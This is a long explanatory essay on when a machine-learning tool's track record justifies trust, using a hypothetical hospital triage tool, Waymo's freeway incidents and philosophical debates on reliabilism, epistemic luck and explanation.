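Suppose a company trains its triage tool twice on the same records, and both versions are right on 90% of the test cases. One may have learned to look for a fast pulse and the other for low blood pressure. If the two signs nearly always occur together in the test cases, the score won't show which version learned which sign. But in a hospital where many patients take drugs that slow the pulse, the version that looks for a fast pulse will miss urgent cases that the other catches. This problem is called underspecification, because the data and the test don't determine which of several rules the training will produce.

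In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal scores on a standard test can differ much more on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All 50 were right on about 76% of the standard test images, with a typical spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged about 20%, and the spread was more than ten times as wide. Those classifiers are old and weak by current standards, but the problem arises whenever a test lacks the cases on which the models disagree.

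Research on image classifiers has since produced more encouraging results about models whose scores clearly differ. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) review it in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a case study. When researchers recreated the ImageNet test with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In a 2026 study, six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset.

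The same pattern appears in the sepsis study, where the new model beat the old one at every site even though its AUC varied from site to site. A hospital choosing between two tools can therefore learn something from results elsewhere if the gap between the tools is large, but it can't tell from a ranking whether the better tool is good enough to use. When tools perform about equally well, their ranking can depend on which cases are in the test. In a 2017 competition to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, redrawing the test cases at random changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

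### From a test score to a wider claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark (a standard test with public data and scores) much as psychologists treat an intelligence test. The score is a measurement, and any conclusion beyond it needs further assumptions. They identify five kinds of conclusion, which the table applies to the triage tool.

| Inference | Claim about the tool | What else has to be true |
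|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do as well on new cases from the same source. | The test cases had no influence on the tool, were drawn independently from one source, and were numerous enough. |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other hospitals' test cases. | Performance is stable across related tasks and populations, and a score on one measure is informative about other measures. |
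| Conceptualisation | It is good at triage. | The test captures the essentials of triage, includes the relevant kinds of patient, and uses a measure that reflects success. |
| Predictability | No tool could do much better. | Researchers have tried enough different models on enough data, and have measured the relevant facts about patients. |
| Decision | The hospital should act on its advice. | The rule for acting on scores reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects on the wider system. |

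These assumptions are sufficient, and weaker ones are sometimes enough. But the failure of even one can undermine the conclusion, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise looking for the weakest assumption first. For ImageNet, generalisation is fairly well supported, because the test set is large and reusing it for years seems to have done little damage. Extrapolation is less well supported, since small distortions of the images can sharply reduce accuracy.

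ImageNet gives each picture one official label, although about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. More photographs would not fix this problem of conceptualisation. The competition allowed for it by counting a model as correct if any of its five guesses matched the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model could therefore get full marks by naming the breed along with "tiger" and "shovel", while a model that named two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog could get none.

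The predictability row concerns bad scores, which people can overinterpret as easily as good ones. A poor score may reflect missing information as well as real unpredictability. In the competition about teenagers, 160 submitted models all did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found relevant facts that the survey had missed. One girl, for example, got better grades than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family.

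A hospital would do well to make its claim as narrow as the decision allows. "This tool ranked our own patients well last spring" requires only the assumptions in the first row, while "this tool is good at triage" requires those in the first three. Deciding to send patients home on the tool's advice also requires the assumptions in the last row.

### Waymo leaves the city streets

Waymo's record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers is strong evidence about its cars' safety in the conditions the record covers. The comparison is limited to surface streets. It excludes freeways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in November 2025 around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

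According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025), Waymo had built its freeway software on the same AI as its city software and tested it in simulation and on closed courses. Employees and their guests had been taking freeway trips for more than a year. The journalist Ethan Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of the company's engineering directors mentioned construction and police activity.

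CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides and then, in June 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU.* (2026) counts 11 cars that had entered closed freeway lanes since October 1. Three of them did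 so on November 9, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to keep cars away from such closures.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed lanes, so these events don't contradict its crash record. A crash count would not distinguish them from uneventful trips, even though entering a closed lane can endanger road workers. The 11 entries don't prove that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Proving that would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The city record could not show in advance how safe the cars would be on freeways, and another 100 million miles on city streets would hardly have helped.

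### Checks before and after the move

Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital at least run a new tool silently on its own patients before using it. A small hospital may have too few patients to do this well. Suppose the hospital across town runs the triage tool on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a crisis, and gets an AUC of 0.80. By a standard formula, the true figure could be from about 0.68 to 0.92. With 10,000 patients and 200 crises, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 0.84. Several similar hospitals could pool their results, but should first check that the tool performs similarly at each one.

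A model that performs well overall can perform worse for some groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC varied little by race, from 0.88 to 0.92, but much more by urgency. It was 0.95 among patients whom staff had classed as less urgent and 0.74 among those needing immediate attention. Ranking patients is harder when nearly all of them are very ill, but a doctor in the resuscitation room should still know that the model is less accurate there.

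Ordinary records may contain few examples of the conditions that worry a hospital most, so testers can create them. For the triage tool, they could delete a patient's temperature, delay a blood result by an hour, or assemble 200 old cases of sepsis without fever. Such stress tests can also reveal differences between two versions of a tool that have equal scores. They are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Waymo had staged rare events on private tracks, including speeding motorcycles and cars flipping over, and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios, but its cars still drove into closed lanes.

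After installation, the hospital needs to watch for drift, a gradual change in the cases or in how well the tool handles them. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week and detected no decline, but their study ran from mid-March to the end of August, so it did not include a winter flu season. They also had about 240 sepsis cases a week, whereas a department that sends home 20 patients a week would see a crisis only every two or three weeks, too seldom to notice a decline quickly. It could instead track things that change sooner, such as patients' ages, the share of missing blood tests, and how many people the tool recommends keeping in.

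Updated software needs new tests, because its old record belongs partly to a different tool. The update may be an improvement, as Epic's second sepsis model was, or it may fail to fix the fault it was meant to address. Late in 2025, Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place, and that federal investigators are examining whether the remedy failed. Before relying on a new version of the triage tool, a hospital could test it on a fixed set of difficult past cases, then run it silently on new patients, and start a separate count of its results.

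## Can a good record justify trust in a tool nobody understands?

Suppose the triage tool has now passed every check. A randomised trial found fewer crises, the hospital across town got the same result with its own patients, and both hospitals test each update. The tool's scores come from a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody, including the company that built it, can explain how it arrives at them. A doctor sees "send home" on the screen and so believes the patient is safe to go. Philosophers disagree about whether the tool's record is enough to justify that belief.

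### Goldman's reliable processes

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Goldman began with examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, and people regard beliefs formed in these ways as unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. The theory doesn't specify an exact success rate, but the rate must be well above half and can be below 100%.

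Reliabilism does not require the believer to understand the process that produced the belief. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) borrow the example of two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing and the expert recognises the bird, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not describe how her brain produced it. Smart and colleagues think that a well-trained bird classifier can justify beliefs in the same way.

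The tool's inputs do matter under this theory. Goldman treated reasoning as only conditionally reliable, meaning it leads to justified conclusions only from justified premises. If a nurse has guessed a patient's blood pressure, the doctor's belief about that patient rests partly on the guess, however good the triage tool's calculations are.

A process can also be reliable when the person using it has no reason to think so. The philosopher Laurence BonJour made this objection in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power or that it is possible. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Goldman's original theory seems to imply that this belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't.

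A hospital can be in the position of Norman, Laurence BonJour's example of a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is reliable. Two hospitals might install the same excellent triage tool, one after testing it on thousands of patients and the other because its chief executive liked the sales presentation. The tool is equally reliable in both, but the second hospital would also have bought a bad tool if the chief executive had liked the presentation.

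Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting a mental list of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles some of the unreliable ones. That may explain why most people side with BonJour, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, instead distinguish two kinds of justification. External justification depends only on whether the process is reliable, while internal justification consists of the reasons someone can give for thinking that it is. A hospital deciding whether to use a tool needs internal justification, because it cannot observe the tool's reliability directly and must rely on evidence, such as a track record.

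### One output, many success rates

A record also has to be of a particular type of process. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to endlessly many types, including seeing, recognising trees by their leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window is solid, though transparent). Some of these types nearly always succeed and others rarely do. Reliabilism can't settle whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

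The same problem arises for the triage tool. Suppose it has advised on 1,000 patients, and doctors have since established what the right advice would have been. The next patient is a 78-year-old woman with no fever who arrives at night.

| Group she belongs to | Past patients | Tool was right | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 92%–95% |
| Over 75 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60%–79% |
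| Over 75, no fever | 40 | 22 | 55% | 38%–71% |
| Over 75, no fever, at night | 5 | 4 | 80% | 28%–99% |

All four success rates apply to the same piece of advice, so a salesman could truthfully quote the 94% and a critic the 55%. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The narrower groups resemble the woman more closely but contain fewer patients, so their success rates are less certain. The narrowest possible group contains only her. The tool's success rate in that group is either 0% or 100%, so calling it reliable there would only mean that it is right about her.

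Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be a general rule for choosing the relevant type, since otherwise people could choose whichever type led to the verdict they already favoured. It must produce sensible verdicts. And it must not covertly rely on a different theory, for example by sorting beliefs into those based on good evidence and those based on bad evidence. Conee and Feldman compare reliabilists who refer to "the relevant type" without defining it to someone who explains a horse's win by saying it was the suitable type of horse.

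Everyday categories don't meet these conditions because they are too broad. A quick glance can justify believing there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't solve the problem either, since the same episode can be an electrochemical process, a visual process and a case of facial recognition at once. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

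A hospital can manage without a theory of justification if it decides in advance to use the narrowest group that contains at least 100 past patients and that doctors have a medical reason to consider separately. For the woman without a fever, this gives a success rate of 70%. The minimum of 100 is arbitrary, and Conee and Feldman could fairly object that no fact about justification depends on it. But the rule would stop people from choosing a group to suit their conclusion, and doctors would no longer rely on a 94% success rate drawn mostly from younger patients when treating a 78-year-old.

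Results for doctors working with a tool also need to be broken down by patient group. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes fewer errors than either the person or the AI alone. They warn that an overall gain can hide a loss in one group. For example, on the same 1,000 patients, doctors alone might make 90 errors, the tool alone 60, and doctors using the tool 50. Among the 100 patients over 75, doctors alone might make 15 errors, the tool alone 30, and doctors using the tool 22. The team makes the fewest errors overall, but the older patients would be better off if their doctors ignored the tool.

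### Success among similar cases

In 2023 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposed a way of choosing the group, which Grote and colleagues describe. He starts by observing that almost any machine-learning tool is unreliable over all possible inputs. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs will also label random static, and most possible images are similarly meaningless. Yet people seem to get justified beliefs from such tools.

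Buijsman addresses this problem by keeping the broad process but measuring its reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one. The range of inputs has to be wide enough that success within it is no accident. Defining a narrower process instead, such as "believing the classifier about ordinary photographs", is hard to defend. A user who sees only the output goes through the same mental steps whatever the photograph was like, so she hardly seems to be using a different process for ordinary photographs.

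This gives a sensible answer when a tool is accurate overall but poor for one group. The triage tool's advice could justify a belief about the feverish 40-year-old, because the tool does well on patients like him, but not a belief about the 78-year-old woman. The doctor may not know that the two cases differ. Buijsman accepts this consequence. Any reliabilist who thinks justification can depend on facts the believer is unaware of must accept it too.

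A more serious objection is that patients can be similar in many ways. The tool might have been right for 62% of the 200 past patients closest to the woman in age and temperature, but for 93% of the 200 closest in pulse and blood pressure. If the hospital picks whichever measure best separates the tool's successes from its failures, it is using the results to choose the range. If it picks the measure on medical grounds, it is assuming that the network treats cases as similar when doctors do. Grote and colleagues note that a deliberate change to an input can cause a grave error even when the change is too small for anyone to notice. The hospital could try several measures of similarity and be cautious when they disagree, but it could still miss the one that matters.

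### Correct by luck

Even a tool that usually does well may be right about a particular case only by luck. Smart and colleagues give the example of someone who believes their cousin is in town because they think they saw him in the street. The cousin is in town, but the man in the street was his twin. The belief is true and the person had a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, based on similar cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. They call being right by accident in this way epistemic luck.

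One proposed remedy is the safety condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a belief is safe if it would be true whenever the person held it. Philosophers usually limit this to situations close to the actual one, so a safe belief is one that could not easily have been false. The triage tool, for example, might correctly clear a man of sepsis because he has no fever. If one in five people with his other symptoms has sepsis without a fever, the tool would have cleared them too, so its output about him is correct but not safe.

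Grote and colleagues report that the philosopher Vandenburgh applied this idea to machine learning in 2023. He argues that a guarantee of accuracy is not enough for a model to produce knowledge, because the model must also register the right features and predict accurately in counterfactual scenarios. The hospital could test this by running the tool on past patients who shared the man's symptoms but had sepsis. If it cleared most of them too, its correct output about him was largely luck.

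The condition is hard to apply to predictions about individuals. A patient with a 1% risk of a crisis could always have had one, so the belief that she will be fine is never quite safe. It makes more sense to ask whether the tool could easily have been wrong that her risk was low. Someone also has to decide which situations count as close, which raises the problem of similarity again. A hospital may not need knowledge in this demanding sense. If the tool is wrong about only one in 500 patients in every group that doctors have reason to distinguish, the hospital can use it responsibly without determining which correct outputs were lucky.

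Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied a related case, in which an AI's action works but its explanation is wrong. A language model did two engineering jobs over repeated rounds. In one, it tried to make programs run faster by choosing instructions for a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine code, and it saw only indirect hardware measurements. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network and could see direct measurements, such as the network's error. Each time, the model explained why its change should help, and the explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

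| Job | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one of the programs, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the training job, the model correctly identified what had made training unstable, but its fix raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

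Chacón Sartori treats the successes that came with wrong explanations as epistemic luck. That seems too strong, because the paper also suggests that the model had learned sound rules of thumb from decades of writing about compilers. A cook who believes that salt makes water boil faster can still make good pasta every time. But when conditions change, someone who misunderstands why a rule works will not know when to stop following it. Comparing the 72% with the success rate of randomly chosen changes would distinguish luck from a good rule of thumb.

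The results come from only two jobs, and Chacón Sartori estimates that the figures for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. The published examples use Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have outperformed.

### Telescopes, drugs and neural networks

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone cannot justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable. He thinks scientists can have good grounds for that belief, but those grounds must include more than the model's record.

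He argues that the general record of deep learning is no help, partly because nobody can count all the failed attempts to train a model. A particular model's record on test cases is more relevant, but models with equal scores may have learned different rules. Real data also often have fat tails, meaning that very unusual cases are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Suppose there are 10,000 rare kinds of patient, each making up one in a million arrivals. Together they make up 1% of arrivals, so a test on 1,000 patients will include about ten patients of these kinds and miss nearly all the kinds. Since nobody understands the model, nobody can work out which of the missing kinds it will get wrong.

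This is a strong argument against assuming that a record will hold in new conditions, but it is weaker for new cases from the same source. If the 1,000 patients are a random sample of those the hospital will see, the tool's error rate on them is a fair estimate of its future error rate, including errors on kinds of patient that were absent from the test. Each output is either right or wrong, so the standard margins of error apply however unusual the patients are. Fat tails matter more when some errors are vastly worse than others, because one unseen case could then do more harm than all the rest.

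Duede also has to explain why people were right to trust some instruments they didn't understand. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of how lenses bend light, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Duede answers that these instruments depend on fixed physical processes. Mercury expands when heated whether or not anyone knows why, so people can test a thermometer to find its limits and then rely on it within them. A deep learning model is a mathematical function, and no such process connects its output directly to the world.

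The ethicist Alex John London defends relying on well-tested medical tools whose workings are unknown, as doctors do with many drugs. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, and few people would say that doctors should have waited to use it until 1971, when researchers discovered its main mechanism.

Duede could reply that a drug is more like a thermometer than like a neural network. Aspirin acts on body chemistry, which is much the same in the next town, while a triage tool may depend on record-keeping habits that change when the hospital redesigns its forms. But this is a difference of degree. Drugs also fail in some patients, and doctors often discover this only by testing and monitoring. A finished model can give the same output for the same input every time, but the relation between its inputs and the truth can change. The important question is therefore whether testers have found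 the conditions in which that relation holds.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. London defends well-tested tools, and a good drug trial provides much more than a list of past successes, because it specifies the patients and the dose and compares the results with an alternative. Duede objects to relying on past success alone. They could still disagree about whether testing a model's behaviour is enough to find its limits. Drug testers can use biology to decide where to look, such as in patients with weak kidneys, but people testing a network that nobody understands have less to guide them.

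### What to add to the record

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sets out computational reliabilism, his theory that a belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. He treats reliability as a tendency, not just a track record, and says people establish it through "reliability indicators". Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of errors. Others concern how well the algorithm fits established science and the judgement of relevant experts, or whether it has survived debate and attempts to replicate its results. None of these requires anyone to trace how the algorithm got from input to output.

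Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the original result was not just overfitting.

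Durán argues that the two researchers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and their network had no connection to research on either. Even a full understanding of which facial measurements the network used would not show that those measurements have anything to do with crime.

Someone who trusts track records could reach the same verdict for a different reason. The network's record came from telling apart two sets of photographs, and about 39% of the people in them were wanted or convicted. Suppose it caught 90% of criminals and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, and the police used it on a population in which 1% were criminals. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 9 criminals and 99 others, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong. The record was for a different task from the one the police would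 use the network for. But noticing this takes some knowledge of crime and of how the researchers collected the photographs, which supports Durán's view that a record needs expert interpretation.

The indicators can also show that a tool is reliable only locally. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Doctors can be wrong, so the mismatch is stronger evidence that the tool fitted local practice poorly than that it would have harmed patients.

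Durán admits that he has no settled way to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them. If one triage tool has the better record and another has more support from experts, a hospital can't use his theory to decide which to buy. The indicators can also overlap. If experts support a tool only because they have read about its trial, counting both their support and the trial would count the same evidence twice.

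Grote and colleagues raise the deeper problem that computational reliabilism relies on experts and professional standards to judge whether a tool is being used properly. In courts and clinics, people are still arguing about what those standards should be. The theory may therefore presuppose the understanding of these tools that it is meant to provide. Durán would probably reply that he promises only a way to direct people's best efforts, not certainty. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail test.

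Ferrario and colleagues add the past performance of the human-AI team to the list of indicators. They also point out that researchers can calculate accuracy only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't determine from any record of accuracy whether to follow the tool or her own judgement about the patient in front of her.

### Users, stakes and certificates

Schmidt and Blatt include the user's thinking in the process that has to be reliable. Their example is KIARA, a research project developing rescue robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. When the robot's camera finds a door, the screen may show "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's weaknesses will treat this as a strong hint, while a novice may take it as certain. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, so a police officer using it in a contaminated laboratory needs to know that the radiation may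 be coming from something else. A good record with trained officers would not show that untrained ones could rely on the same robot.

They also argue that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. If entering a dangerous room is 9 times as bad as needlessly staying out of a safe one, then by the same calculation as for the triage tool, an officer should act on an all-clear only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If entering is 999 times as bad, the all-clear must be more than 99.9% likely to be right. Some philosophers object that the stakes affect only what people should do with a belief, not how well justified it is. A police force doesn't need to settle that dispute, because on either view it should demand stronger evidence before sending someone in when the stakes are higher.

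Most officers can't assess this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess the robot together with the people who use it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the robot's main parts, the important design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. In Schmidt and Blatt's view, computational reliabilism therefore requires some transparency, but not a full explanation of every output.

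A certificate is only as good as the tests behind it. Duede similarly argues that a physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word only because someone has checked the proof. An opaque model has no proof to check, so the certifier has to rely on tests and documents. If these are just the company's own record of past successes, the certificate adds no new evidence.

### When the decision is about someone else

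Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable black box can justify a belief, but they deny that this is enough to justify a decision with serious consequences for another person. They argue that moral justification also requires that people can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it. A prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of a risk score can't tell the model about circumstances missing from its inputs. Since the model can't provide a way to contest the decision or be accountable for it, institutions need human procedures that provide both.

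Opacity is only part of this problem. A printed table that awards points for age and past convictions is transparent, but it makes no allowance for new circumstances either. An opaque score could still be one piece of evidence at a hearing where the prisoner can speak and the judge must give reasons. Opacity does make some decisions harder to challenge. A loan applicant whose file wrongly lists a bankruptcy may not think to correct it unless she learns that it counted against her.

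Appeals often make decisions more accurate by bringing in facts that the tool lacked, and a reliabilist could answer that this is why they matter. But many people would still think that the prisoner deserved a hearing even if appeals left the number of errors unchanged, which suggests that contestability is a separate requirement and not just another indicator of reliability. The hearing also has to be able to change the result, because it adds very little if the judge follows the score whatever the prisoner says.

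### What looking inside adds

Inspecting a tool can reveal a weakness before it appears in the record. If the hospital learns that its triage tool relies heavily on fever, it can predict errors with older patients before any of them are harmed. Inspection can also help the hospital choose between two tools with equal records and decide which past patients to count as similar to the next one.

LIME, a common method for explaining a tool's predictions, builds a simple model that imitates the tool's behaviour on inputs similar to a single case. Durán describes how it can show that sneezing and a headache counted towards a prediction of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. Duede objects that methods like this estimate how the output would change if the inputs changed slightly, and don't recover the general rule the tool follows. He adds that some of the methods available when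 he was writing in 2022 had proved fragile in tests.

An explanation can fail by misdescribing what the tool did, or by correctly describing a tool that relies on a bad clue. The hospital can check for the first problem by changing the feature the explanation names. If fever supposedly drove the score, lowering the recorded temperature should change it. To check for the second, the hospital would need to find out whether fever predicts a crisis in patients like this one.

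An explanation merely reassures when it would sound just as convincing if the output were wrong. In Chacón Sartori's experiments, the model had to set out a consistent chain of reasoning in every round, so consistency could not help anyone tell good explanations from bad ones.

A hospital can measure how much a tool's explanations help doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and doctors find its explanation convincing in 810 of those 900 and in 80 of the 100 cases where it is wrong. When the explanation is convincing, the tool is right 91% of the time, hardly better than its overall rate of 90%. If doctors found the explanation convincing in only 30 of the wrong cases, the figure would be 96%, and an unconvincing explanation would be a useful warning, since the tool would be right in only 56% of those cases. Both kinds of explanation might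 feel equally helpful to the doctors, so the hospital would need a record of right and wrong outputs to tell which kind it had.
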